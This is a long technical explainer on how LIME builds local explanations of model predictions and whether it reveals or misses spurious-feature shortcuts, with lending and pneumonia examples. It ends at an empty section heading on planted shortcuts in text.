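# LIME explanations and spurious correlations in lending, investment and diagnosis

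## What LIME is for and what counts as a spurious feature

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for models whose internal workings are too complicated for anyone to follow. LIME treats such a model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. It makes altered copies of the case in question, runs the model on them, fits a much simpler model (the surrogate) to the outputs, and reports the surrogate's largest weights.

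What comes out is a short list of features with numbers beside them. Take two invented people. A lender's model puts the chance that a woman will default on a personal loan at 31%, above the lender's limit of 20%, and the lender declines her. A hospital's model puts the chance that a man with a cough has pneumonia at 64% and flags him as high risk. LIME might return these lists:

| Declined applicant | Weight | Flagged patient | Weight |
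|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above 40% of income | +0.09 | Oxygen saturation below 92% | +0.15 |
| Two late payments in the past year | +0.07 | Temperature above 38.5 °C | +0.12 |
| Applied through a referral partner | +0.06 | X-ray taken on a portable machine | +0.10 |
| Six years in the same job | −0.04 | No chest pain | −0.05 |

Each number is an attribution, the weight the explanation gives to one feature for one prediction. Its sign shows whether the feature counts towards or against an outcome such as default or pneumonia. The list is kept short because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated the idea with a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Credit Risk Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) presents lending decisions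 in much the same way, with a separate LIME plot for each applicant.

### Who reads the list

A model validator, who checks a model independently of the team that built it, learns little from the declined applicant's list alone. She wants to know whether the model behaves sensibly across thousands of applicants, so she reads many lists and looks for an input that keeps appearing where it shouldn't. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, which describe the model's overall behaviour, while individual customers need local explanations of their own results. LIME produces only local explanations, so a validator who uses it has to assemble the overall picture from a sample of them.

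The loan officer has the narrower problem of whether to follow the model or overrule it. In November 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) summarised 13 workshops on banks' use of AI. It described credit-scoring models as support for a human decision, except in small retail loans, where banks sometimes automate the decision.

The applicant wants to know why she was refused and whether she can change that. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act set requirements for telling people the reasons for certain adverse credit decisions. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* that attribution scores may inform the lender's review of those reasons but do not by themselves make the reasons legally sufficient. Raw weights would not help the applicant much either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues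 suggest that a layperson may do better with a counterfactual, such as a statement that she would have been approved with 15% less debt.

The clinician has to decide whether to act on the flag. Ribeiro and colleagues expected her to compare the list with what she already knows about disease, and to accept or reject the prediction according to whether the reasons make sense. They claimed that explanations help people to trust and use models well "if the explanations are faithful and intelligible." The clinician can judge whether the list is intelligible, but she cannot tell from the list whether it is faithful to the model.

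### How widely lenders and clinics use LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its many variants, reports that 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper by January 2025. In credit, LIME is usually used alongside SHAP, which divides the difference between a model's output for one case and a baseline output among the features, so that the baseline and the shares add up exactly to the output. Each share is a Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory that averages a feature's contribution over all possible combinations of the other features.

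Geng and colleagues write that financial institutions commonly adopt both methods, and *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of lending research that uses large language models, finds them the most common tools for explaining a model after the fact. The best figures from firms themselves come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority that 118 firms answered. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The two most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs, at 72%, and SHAP at 64%, so LIME was less common than either. These percentages cover every use of AI in the firms, from fraud detection to internal operations, so they are only a rough guide to lending. They are also no longer the latest, because the two authorities have since run a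 fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. Banks at the ECB workshops used explanation tools when monitoring their models, but had no uniform understanding of explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors, which suggests that insurers could make the use of a complex model conditional on a tool such as LIME or Shapley values, while recognising the limits of such tools.

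Clinical use is much harder to establish. Knab and colleagues name healthcare among the fields where researchers have applied LIME, but neither a paper that applies it to patient records nor a citation count shows that doctors on a ward are given LIME's lists of features.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

The referral partner in the third row of the table might have passed on a batch of fraudulent applications during the years covered by the training data, and since stopped. Applying through the partner would then predict default in those data, even though it doesn't make an honest applicant less able to repay. Similarly, staff wheel the portable X-ray machine to patients too ill to walk to the radiology department, so its images come disproportionately from people with pneumonia, even though the machine doesn't cause the disease.

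A spurious feature is an input that predicts the outcome in the training data but has no meaningful link to how the outcome arises. This definition follows *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which gives the example of a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag is clinically irrelevant to the patient's age, but if every X-ray of a child who has not reached puberty happens to carry it, a model can predict age from the tag. Statistics computed from the training data cannot settle whether a feature is spurious. As Adebayo and colleagues say, that takes someone who knows the field.

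Whether a feature is spurious is not always obvious. A feature does not have to be a cause to be valid. Fever does not cause pneumonia, but it is an effect of the infection, and that link is enough. The portable X-ray machine is harder to judge. The choice of machine carries some information about how ill the patient is, but that information depends on one hospital's habits, which counts against the feature. A model that relies on the machine will go wrong in a hospital that takes every X-ray at the bedside.

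A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when the model relies on it. A model can have the referral field among its inputs without using it. Shortcuts are hard to catch with the usual checks. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome in both the training data and the validation data, which developers hold back for testing. A model that used the ID would have scored well on both. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real case similar to the invented one here, in which a model trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

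### Three ways for the list and the model to be related

Sometimes the model uses a shortcut and LIME reveals it. The lender's model penalises applicants who came through the partner, and the validator sees the partner on many of LIME's lists and has the field removed. In the hospital, a clinician notices the portable machine among the reasons and asks the developers why it is there. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME partly to expose such shortcuts. They argued that a leaked patient ID would show up in the explanations. They also trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to test whether people could notice the shortcut.

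LIME can also make a false attribution, listing a feature that the model does not use for this case. Suppose the lender's model ignores the referral partner, and the +0.06 is a by-product of how LIME made its altered copies and fitted a simple model to them. The lender then gives the applicant a reason that had nothing to do with her refusal. She reapplies directly, and the lender turns her down again. On the ward, a doctor sees the portable machine on the list, concludes that the model is responding to the equipment, and dismisses a flag that was based on the patient's oxygen and temperature.

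The model can also use a shortcut that the list does not show, which is called a missed shortcut. The model penalises the partner's applicants, but the officer sees only debt, late payments and job history, finds nothing to question and signs the refusal. The doctor sees low oxygen and a fever, both good reasons to suspect pneumonia, and trusts a flag that the model based mostly on the machine.

These examples are illustrations, and the harm in them is assumed rather than measured. But they do show that a list with the referral partner on it looks the same whether or not the model uses the partner, and that a list that omits a shortcut the model uses looks like the list of a sound model. The validator may be able to tell these cases apart by running tests on the model itself, but the officer, the applicant and the doctor usually have only the list.

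Adebayo and colleagues measured each kind of error by training pairs of image models, one that relied on a planted signal such as the hospital tag and one that did not. To measure false alarms, they compared the two models' explanations for images with the tag. If these look alike, a user may wrongly conclude that the sound model relies on the tag. They also compared explanations for images without the tag, to see whether a user who didn't know about it would get any warning. If these look alike, the user can't tell from them that the faulty model relies on the tag. The researchers tested attribution maps computed from a neural network's gradients, a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance, and a method that ranks training examples by influence. These methods did poorly on both measures. The researchers did not test LIME, so their results are a reason to look for the same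 errors in it but don't show how often it makes them.

### What the weights mean, what the model uses, what causes the outcome

Readers of a LIME list easily run together three questions that need different evidence.

The list itself answers only the question of what the surrogate weights. In the simplest reading, +0.06 beside the referral partner means that the surrogate's estimate of default is six percentage points higher with that feature present than without it. Even specialists can lose hold of this. A footnote in Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' paper describes LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors whose altered values produce outputs similar to the original. Taken literally, that is backwards: if changing a factor barely moves the output, its weight should be close to zero. (LIME does favour similarity in another place, when it gives more influence to altered copies that resemble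 the original case.)

Whether the model uses the feature is a question about the black box, and the direct way to answer it is to change the feature and watch the output. Adebayo and colleagues turn this into a score. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the model picks for image $x$, $x + c$ for the same image with the signal $c$ added, and $j$ for the class that the signal accompanies in the training data. The spurious score is

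$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big),$$

the share of images outside class $j$ that the model moves into it once the signal appears. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. A lender could do something similar for the declined applicant by switching her referral field and rerunning the model. If the estimate stays at 31%, the field on its own made no difference to her, though it may still matter for other people. Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about LIME's output: a feature can be important to a model overall and unimportant near a particular case, or the other way round.

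LIME can agree with another explanation method even when both are wrong. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study of bond default, starts from the hypothesis that LIME and SHAP should agree when a model is easy to interpret, and uses the correlation between their results to measure interpretability. A high correlation would not prove to an investor that the listed features drive the model's forecast, because both methods work from the model's inputs and outputs and can make the same mistake.

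Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model does not show what causes default or disease. If the applicant follows a letter's advice to pay down her debt, the model's estimate may fall and she may get the loan. But whether she has become more likely to repay depends on her finances, and finding out requires evidence about borrowers. Similarly, if a doctor gives the patient oxygen, his saturation reading will rise and the model's estimate may well fall, even though he still has pneumonia.

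## How LIME builds an explanation, step by step

A LIME weight is a regression coefficient. The +0.06 beside the referral partner is that field's coefficient in a linear equation, which LIME fits to the model's outputs on several thousand altered copies of the application. Ribeiro and colleagues left several choices in this procedure open. The software uses default settings for them, some of which can change the list considerably.

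### Turning the case into on/off features

An image model takes in a number for every pixel, and a text model may turn each word into a long string of numbers. Nobody could read an explanation in those terms, so LIME restates the case using interpretable features that are either on or off. In a text, each feature is a word, which is present or absent. In an image, each feature is a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour (a superpixel). Here $x$ is the case in the model's own format, and $x'$ is the same case as a row of ones (on) and zeros (off). Every entry in $x'$ is one, because all of the case's words are present or all of its patches are visible.

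Tables need an extra step, because a number such as income can't be absent. According to its documentation, the LIME package for Python splits every numerical column by default into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data. If a quarter of past applicants had debts above 40% of their income, and the declined applicant does too, one of her features is "debt above 40% of income", which is on for anyone in that range. For a categorical field, such as the referral partner, the feature is on for anyone with the same value as hers.

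This step discards information. An applicant whose debts are 41% of her income gets the same feature value as one whose debts are 90%. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, in the default version for tables, two cases in the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them different outputs. But an applicant at 39% is just across the boundary, and her explanation may look quite different from that of the applicant at 41%.

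### Altering the case and running the model

With text, LIME deletes words. In the original method, it chooses at random how many words to keep and then which ones. Ribeiro's 2016 blog post *LIME* gives the example of a model that judges whether the sentence "I hate this movie" is positive or negative. LIME runs the model on "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and so on. If the output changes whenever "hate" is missing and hardly changes otherwise, "hate" will get nearly all the weight.

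With images, LIME covers patches. The LIME paper describes greying them out, while the software fills each one with its own average colour, which can hide surprisingly little. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) covered all but one of the 11 patches in a photograph that a neural network had classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. With average colours, the dog's outlines remained visible and the probability only fell to 77%. With solid black, the network's top answer became Siberian husky.

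For tabular data, LIME creates variations of a case by replacing its values. In the package's source file *lime tabular*, the program picks a range for each column at random, in proportion to how common that range is in the training data, and then draws a number from within it. It records a one if the range matches that of the case being explained and a zero if it doesn't. Because it handles each column separately, it can produce combinations that no real applicant has, a problem discussed in a later section.

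With quartiles, a randomly drawn value falls in the applicant's own range a quarter of the time. If she has 20 numerical features, the average perturbed sample falls outside her range on 15 of them. Most perturbed samples are therefore closer to random applicants than to slightly adjusted copies of her application.

LIME then runs the model on every sample and records the output, such as the probability of default. This step can be slow. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

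### Weighting the samples and fitting the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case $x$ as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big\{ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \big\}.$$

$f$ is the black-box model, and $g$ is a candidate surrogate from a family $G$ of simple models, in practice linear ones. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ near the case $x$, $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate with the smallest sum of $\mathcal{L}$ and $\Omega(g)$.

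Nearness comes from a formula called an exponential kernel:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

$D(x,z)$ is the distance between the case and a perturbed sample $z$, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. A sample identical to the case has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows. It falls quickly when $\sigma$ is small, so only close samples count, while a large $\sigma$ gives remote samples almost as much weight as close ones.

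The measure of bad imitation is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\big)^2.$$

$N$ is the number of perturbed samples. Each sample appears in the formula twice, as $z_i$ in the format the model needs and as $z'_i$ in ones and zeros. The surrogate uses only $z'_i$. It adds up the weights of the features marked 1, and the software also adds a constant. An error on a sample with a kernel weight of 0.5 counts half as much as the same error on the case itself.

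The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the list short because it is zero if the surrogate uses at most $K$ features and infinite if it uses more. Trying every possible set of $K$ features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues devised a shortcut based on the Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. LIME gradually lowers the Lasso penalty to let features in and keeps the first $K$. It then refits the equation by least squares with only those features.

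For lists of up to six features, the software instead adds one feature at a time, always the one that improves the fit most. For longer lists, including the default of ten, it fits all the features together and keeps those with the largest weights. It then fits the final equation by ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with 5,000 samples and the usual settings, this shrinkage makes virtually no difference. The cut-off at $K$ can matter much more. If the referral partner has the eleventh-largest weight, a list of ten leaves it out, and the reader can't tell that it was close.

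| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off feature | Word | Patch of similar pixels | Range of values, or a category |
| Alteration | Delete the word | Fill with the patch's average colour | Draw a new value from the training data |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine, multiplied by 100 | Cosine | Euclidean, on the ones and zeros |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

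These are the Python package's defaults. The widths for text and images look very different but are equivalent, because the package scales distance differently for each.

### Reading the weights

In the last step, the software displays the explanation. For text and tables, it draws a bar for each listed feature. For images, it highlights patches, and by default it shows only the top five that count towards the class. Patches that count against the class appear only if the user asks for them.

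LIME's weights are meant to be added together. In a blog post, Ribeiro uses LIME to explain a model that sorts messages from old internet discussion groups into Christian and atheist ones. The model gives one message a 0.57 probability of being atheist, and LIME gives the words "Host" and "NNTP", both from its header, weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should bring the probability down to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and Ribeiro reports that the model's actual output comes close to that. Anyone with access to the model can test the weights this way.

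In a table, a weight compares the applicant's range with all the other ranges. Suppose that every sample counts equally and that each feature has $p$ equally common ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg show that, with many samples, the weight of feature $j$ approaches

$$\frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the same range as } x_j\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(z)\big]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the perturbed samples. This equals the average output for samples inside her range minus the average for samples outside it. An applicant with middling debts can therefore get a weight near zero for debt even if the model depends heavily on it, because the higher and lower ranges cancel out. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model that had ten inputs. With four ranges per input, the weights were clearly visible. With five, the case fell in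 the middle range each time, and all ten weights nearly vanished.

### One model, two explanations

A small example shows how much LIME's explanation depends on the weighting. Suppose a lender's model has two on/off features, recent late payments and high debt. It puts the risk of default at 0.80 for an applicant with both and at 0.30 for everyone else, and we use LIME to explain the 0.80 prediction.

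| Late payments | High debt | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, farthest point dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.80 |
| On | Off | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| Off | On | 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.30 |
| Off | Off | 0.30 | 0.175 | −0.20 |

The first fit gives all four combinations equal weight. The average risk is 0.55 with late payments and 0.30 without them, so the coefficient of late payments is 0.25. By symmetry, the coefficient of high debt is also 0.25. The best-fitting constant is 0.175, so the surrogate's estimate for the applicant is 0.175 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.675, well below 0.80.

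If we drop the combination farthest from her, with both features off, three points remain, and an equation with a constant and two coefficients can fit them exactly. Each feature now gets a coefficient of 0.50. The model and the applicant are the same, but the reported effect of each feature has doubled.

Both lists are partly correct. The larger weights give the right result if she clears her late payments and keeps her debt, which lowers her risk by 0.50, but they imply an impossible risk of −0.20 if she fixes both problems. The smaller weights give the right result if she fixes both, which also lowers her risk by 0.50 in total, but they imply a risk of 0.55 if she fixes only one, when the model would give her 0.30. No pair of added weights can express the model's rule, which is that the risk is high only when both features are present.

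### How local the explanation is

Real kernels fall between these two extremes. In the two-feature case, let $a$ be the weight of a sample with one feature changed. The exponential kernel then gives a sample with both changed a weight of $a^2$. If the four combinations are equally common among the samples, the coefficient of the first feature is

$$w_1 = \frac{\Delta_{\text{on}} + a\,\Delta_{\text{off}}}{1 + a}.$$

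$\Delta_{\text{on}}$ is the effect on the model's output of switching the first feature on while the other feature is on, as it is for this applicant. $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ is the same effect for people for whom the other feature is off. In the example, these are 0.50 and 0, so the weight is 0.50/(1 + $a$). It slides from 0.25 to 0.50 as the kernel narrows. The default width makes $a$ about 0.64, which gives a weight of 0.30. (The code takes the square root of the kernel formula above, which makes the kernel somewhat wider for the same $\sigma$.)

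The formula also shows how LIME can make a false attribution. Suppose the two features are late payments and the referral partner. The partner adds 0.16 to the model's estimated risk for people without late payments, but has no effect for people with them, like the declined applicant. At the default width, LIME gives the partner a weight of 0.16 × 0.64/1.64, or about +0.06. The applicant reads that the partner counted against her, although it had no effect on her result and the weight comes from how the model treats people without late payments.

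Garreau and von Luxburg proved that, with the default sampling and no feature selection, a feature the model never uses gets a weight of zero apart from sampling noise. But they also found that the sign of a weight can depend on the kernel width, and showed this with a model trained on wine data. If a feature raises the output for cases similar to the one being explained and lowers it for others, a narrow kernel gives a positive weight and a wide one may give a negative weight.

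The default width for tables is very large. If a sample differs from the case in every one of $d$ columns, its squared distance is $d$, and the default width gives it a weight of about 0.41 whatever $d$ is. So even the least similar applicant possible counts for about 41% as much as the applicant herself. (The code sets the width to 0.75√$d$. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75$d$), which is larger.) The average sample, with three quarters of its features changed, gets about 0.51. The defaults for text and images are stricter. A message with half its words deleted gets a weight of about 0.50, and one with nine tenths deleted gets only 0.02.

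Sources disagree about whether the kernel should be wide. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, because the weights all shrink towards zero when the kernel is very narrow and behave erratically at intermediate widths. They consider the default satisfactory. SLDS LMU's *LIME Pitfalls*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, criticises wide kernels for letting distant points shape the explanation, but warns that a narrow kernel leaves few samples and may fit noise. For someone asking why she was refused a loan, the objection to wide kernels seems more serious, because a stable answer about applicants in general wouldn't address her question. But narrowing the kernel alone doesn't solve the problem for tabular data, because the samples themselves are so far away. With 20 numerical features, the closest of 5,000 samples will typically differ from her in about seven.

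Other programs that bear LIME's name have different defaults. The R version, documented in *Package 'lime'*, uses Gower distance, a measure designed for mixed kinds of data, and ignores the kernel width unless the user chooses another distance. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the Python package, sets the width for tables to 25, which is so wide that with 20 columns every sample counts almost equally. A version from the DEEL project draws only 150 samples and uses a width of 45. According to its documentation, users must adapt the width to the size of the input, or all the weights may end up close to zero. For anyone to reproduce its explanations, a bank or hospital that reports using LIME would therefore also need to state the program, the distance and the width.

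### Local fidelity

A least-squares fit always produces coefficients, even when a straight line is a hopeless description of the data. Local fidelity is how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on the weighted samples. The usual measure is a weighted $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2}{\sum \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. The numerator is the error that the surrogate leaves, and the denominator is the error from guessing the average every time. A value of 1 means a perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate is no better than the average.

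In the two-feature example with equal weights, the surrogate misses each of the four outputs by 0.125, so the numerator is 4 × 0.125² = 0.0625. The denominator is 0.1875, and $R^2$ is about 0.67. With the farthest point dropped, $R^2$ is exactly 1, but this is no evidence for the surrogate, because the equation would have fitted any three outputs perfectly. The surrogate's prediction of −0.20 for the dropped combination shows that a perfect score means little away from the fitted points.

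Another useful check is to compare the surrogate's estimate for the case itself with the model's output. In a credit example from the LMU slides, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives a probability of 0.143 for one person. A linear surrogate with three features (age, checking account and loan duration) gives 0.283, nearly twice as high. A more flexible surrogate with curves for all nine features gives 0.148 but is much harder to read. If this were the risk of default and the lender's limit were 20%, a lender using the forest would approve the person, but the linear surrogate would give reasons for a rejection.

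Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that one can estimate an explanation's faithfulness from the perturbed samples and show it to the user. The Python package calculates the weighted $R^2$ and stores it with the explanation, but its documentation lists no option for putting the score on the chart. The user can show the model's predicted probabilities from $f$ beside the bars from $g$, but nothing on the page indicates whether the two agree. The package can also print the surrogate's estimate for the case, but this option is off by default. A loan officer could not tell from the chart whether the $R^2$ was 0.95 or 0.15.

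The original paper describes two limits that no choice of kernel width removes. The first is that the interpretable features may not be able to represent what the model relies on. If a model calls photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, switching patches on and off can't reveal the reason, because no patch is responsible. The same would hold if the portable X-ray machine gave its images a slightly different overall contrast. A model could use that contrast as a shortcut, and LIME couldn't report it because none of its features would represent it.

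The other limit is that LIME's explanation is linear. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. In Sokol and Flach's dog example, LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3, which suggests that each contributes a lot on its own. With only the first patch uncovered, the network already gave the right breed a probability of 77%. Uncovering the second as well added four percentage points, rather than the thirty its weight would suggest.

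### Choosing which cases to show

If a validator picks a few cases at random, their explanations may all be similar. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which selects a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible.

It starts by running LIME on many cases and putting the sizes of the weights into a grid $W$, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of feature $j$ is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so features with large weights in many explanations score highest. The coverage of a set of cases $V$ is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

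$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, so a feature counts once no matter how many of the chosen cases contain it. The validator sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations she is willing to read. Finding the best set of that size is computationally hard, so the procedure repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage the most.

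Suppose one applicant's list contains debt, late payments and job history, a second applicant's contains debt and late payments, and a third's contains only the referral partner. The procedure picks the first applicant. The second would then add nothing new, so the procedure picks the third next, even if the referral partner has low importance. The word "submodular" refers to this pattern of diminishing returns. This property guarantees that picking applicants one at a time reaches at least 1 − 1/$e$, about 63%, of the best possible coverage. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, people chose the sounder of two text classifiers more often when submodular pick selected the examples than when the examples were random.

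Submodular pick's preference for features it hasn't yet shown helps reveal shortcuts, but it can still miss rare ones. By default, the software explains 1,000 randomly chosen cases and shows five. If the referral partner sent one applicant in 500, about two of the 1,000 will have come through it, so the partner's importance will be tiny. Meanwhile, 20 numerical columns produce 80 ranges, and five lists of ten features can cover at most 50 of them, so more common features may well fill the lists. Submodular pick also relies entirely on LIME's weights. If LIME leaves the partner off an applicant's list, the procedure won't count the partner when choosing whether to show her case to the validator, however heavily the model penalised her for it.

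## Whether LIME reveals a shortcut the model has learned

To measure how often LIME lists a shortcut that a model uses, researchers plant one in the training data so that they know what a correct explanation would show. In these tests, LIME has nearly always found the shortcut when it is a single word in a text. It has done worse when the shortcut combines two words, and its results on images have been unreliable.

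### How training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a model so that it makes fewer errors on past cases. It doesn't distinguish signs of pneumonia from signs of how the radiology department takes its X-rays. If use of the portable X-ray machine is correlated with pneumonia in the training data, the model can reduce its errors by relying on the traces that machine leaves in the image, which may be easier to learn than faint shadows in the lungs.

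*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that shortcuts like the leaked patient ID survive testing because the test data often contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. The cases that would expose the shortcut, such as pneumonia patients who walked to the radiology department, are rare in the data, so errors on them barely affect the average.

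A shortcut can also be rare in the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, but the model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name from the negative reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review containing the name associated with the opposite sentiment.

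Medicine has several documented cases besides the hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) describe two in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*. During the pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues examined models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays and found that some relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" that marks the right side of the image. Deasy and colleagues built a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records, without first choosing which to include, and found that a visit from a priest was one of its strong predictors of imminent death.

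The priest's visit does help predict death, presumably because people call a priest when they already believe the patient is dying. But Abgrall and colleagues point out that if the pattern of visits changed, the model could misjudge patients' chances, and staff might act too slowly or intervene unnecessarily.

Researchers can sometimes show that a model uses a shortcut without identifying the shortcut. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blanked out parts of chest X-rays from a collection of about 93,000. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Models trained on whole images did better on X-rays with the lungs removed than on X-rays showing only the lungs. A model trained on X-rays with a whole rectangle around the lungs removed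 still reached 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple formula using the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray. Some of this performance may be legitimate, because signs of certain conditions can show outside the lungs. When the same test was applied to photographs of the eye, the models were close to guessing without the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma, as one would hope.

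A credit model can learn a shortcut in the same way, although the referral partner example is invented, unlike the medical cases. The COVID-19 researchers used heat maps and artificially altered images, and Sourget and colleagues used masking and SHAP, so neither discovery is evidence that LIME reveals shortcuts.

### The 2016 experiments

The best-known evidence that LIME can expose a shortcut comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues with photographs of wolves and huskies. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

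The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

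| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the shortcut was easy to spot. Snow is obvious in a photograph and easy to name. The students knew what a spurious correlation was, and both mistakes were clues that the classifier relied on snow, which nearly half of the students had already mentioned. No group reviewed the predictions a second time without explanations, so some students may have changed their minds simply by thinking again. The experiment also didn't include a sound classifier, so it can't show whether students would have kept their trust in a reliable model after seeing LIME's explanations.

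Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup experiment did include a better model, and its participants were not specialists. The researchers trained one classifier on the original Christian and atheist messages and another after removing many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. One such word, "Posting", appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them atheist. They then tested both classifiers on web pages about religion.

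| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the wrong classifier. For each version of the experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them both classifiers' explanations for six messages, with up to six words in each explanation. Participants were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words one by one until the prediction changes. But the simpler method also worked well, so much of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of words.

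In a follow-up, similar participants improved the bad classifier by crossing out words that LIME had listed. Ten people each marked words, the researchers retrained the classifier without each person's words, and new participants repeated the process on the resulting classifiers for two more rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and each finished classifier took about 11 minutes of human work. With submodular pick, participants removed 200 words on average, of which 174 were selected by at least half of the participants.

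These participants had an easier task than the loan officer. They were either comparing two classifiers or looking for words to delete, and they needed no expertise to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The officer has only one model and one applicant, and a lender might have a sensible reason to consider the referral partner.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME without human readers, using book and DVD reviews. They trained simple models that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words LIME should find, and had LIME list ten words per review. LIME found over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME can recover what a model relies on, though the list had room for every word the model used and the researchers drew 15,000 perturbed samples, three times the package's default. In another test, they added ten artificial features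 that predicted the outcome in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A simulated user then used LIME's explanations to choose between two models with almost equal validation accuracy. It chose well, especially with submodular pick, but the researchers had programmed it to distrust every artificial feature it saw.

### Planted shortcuts in text

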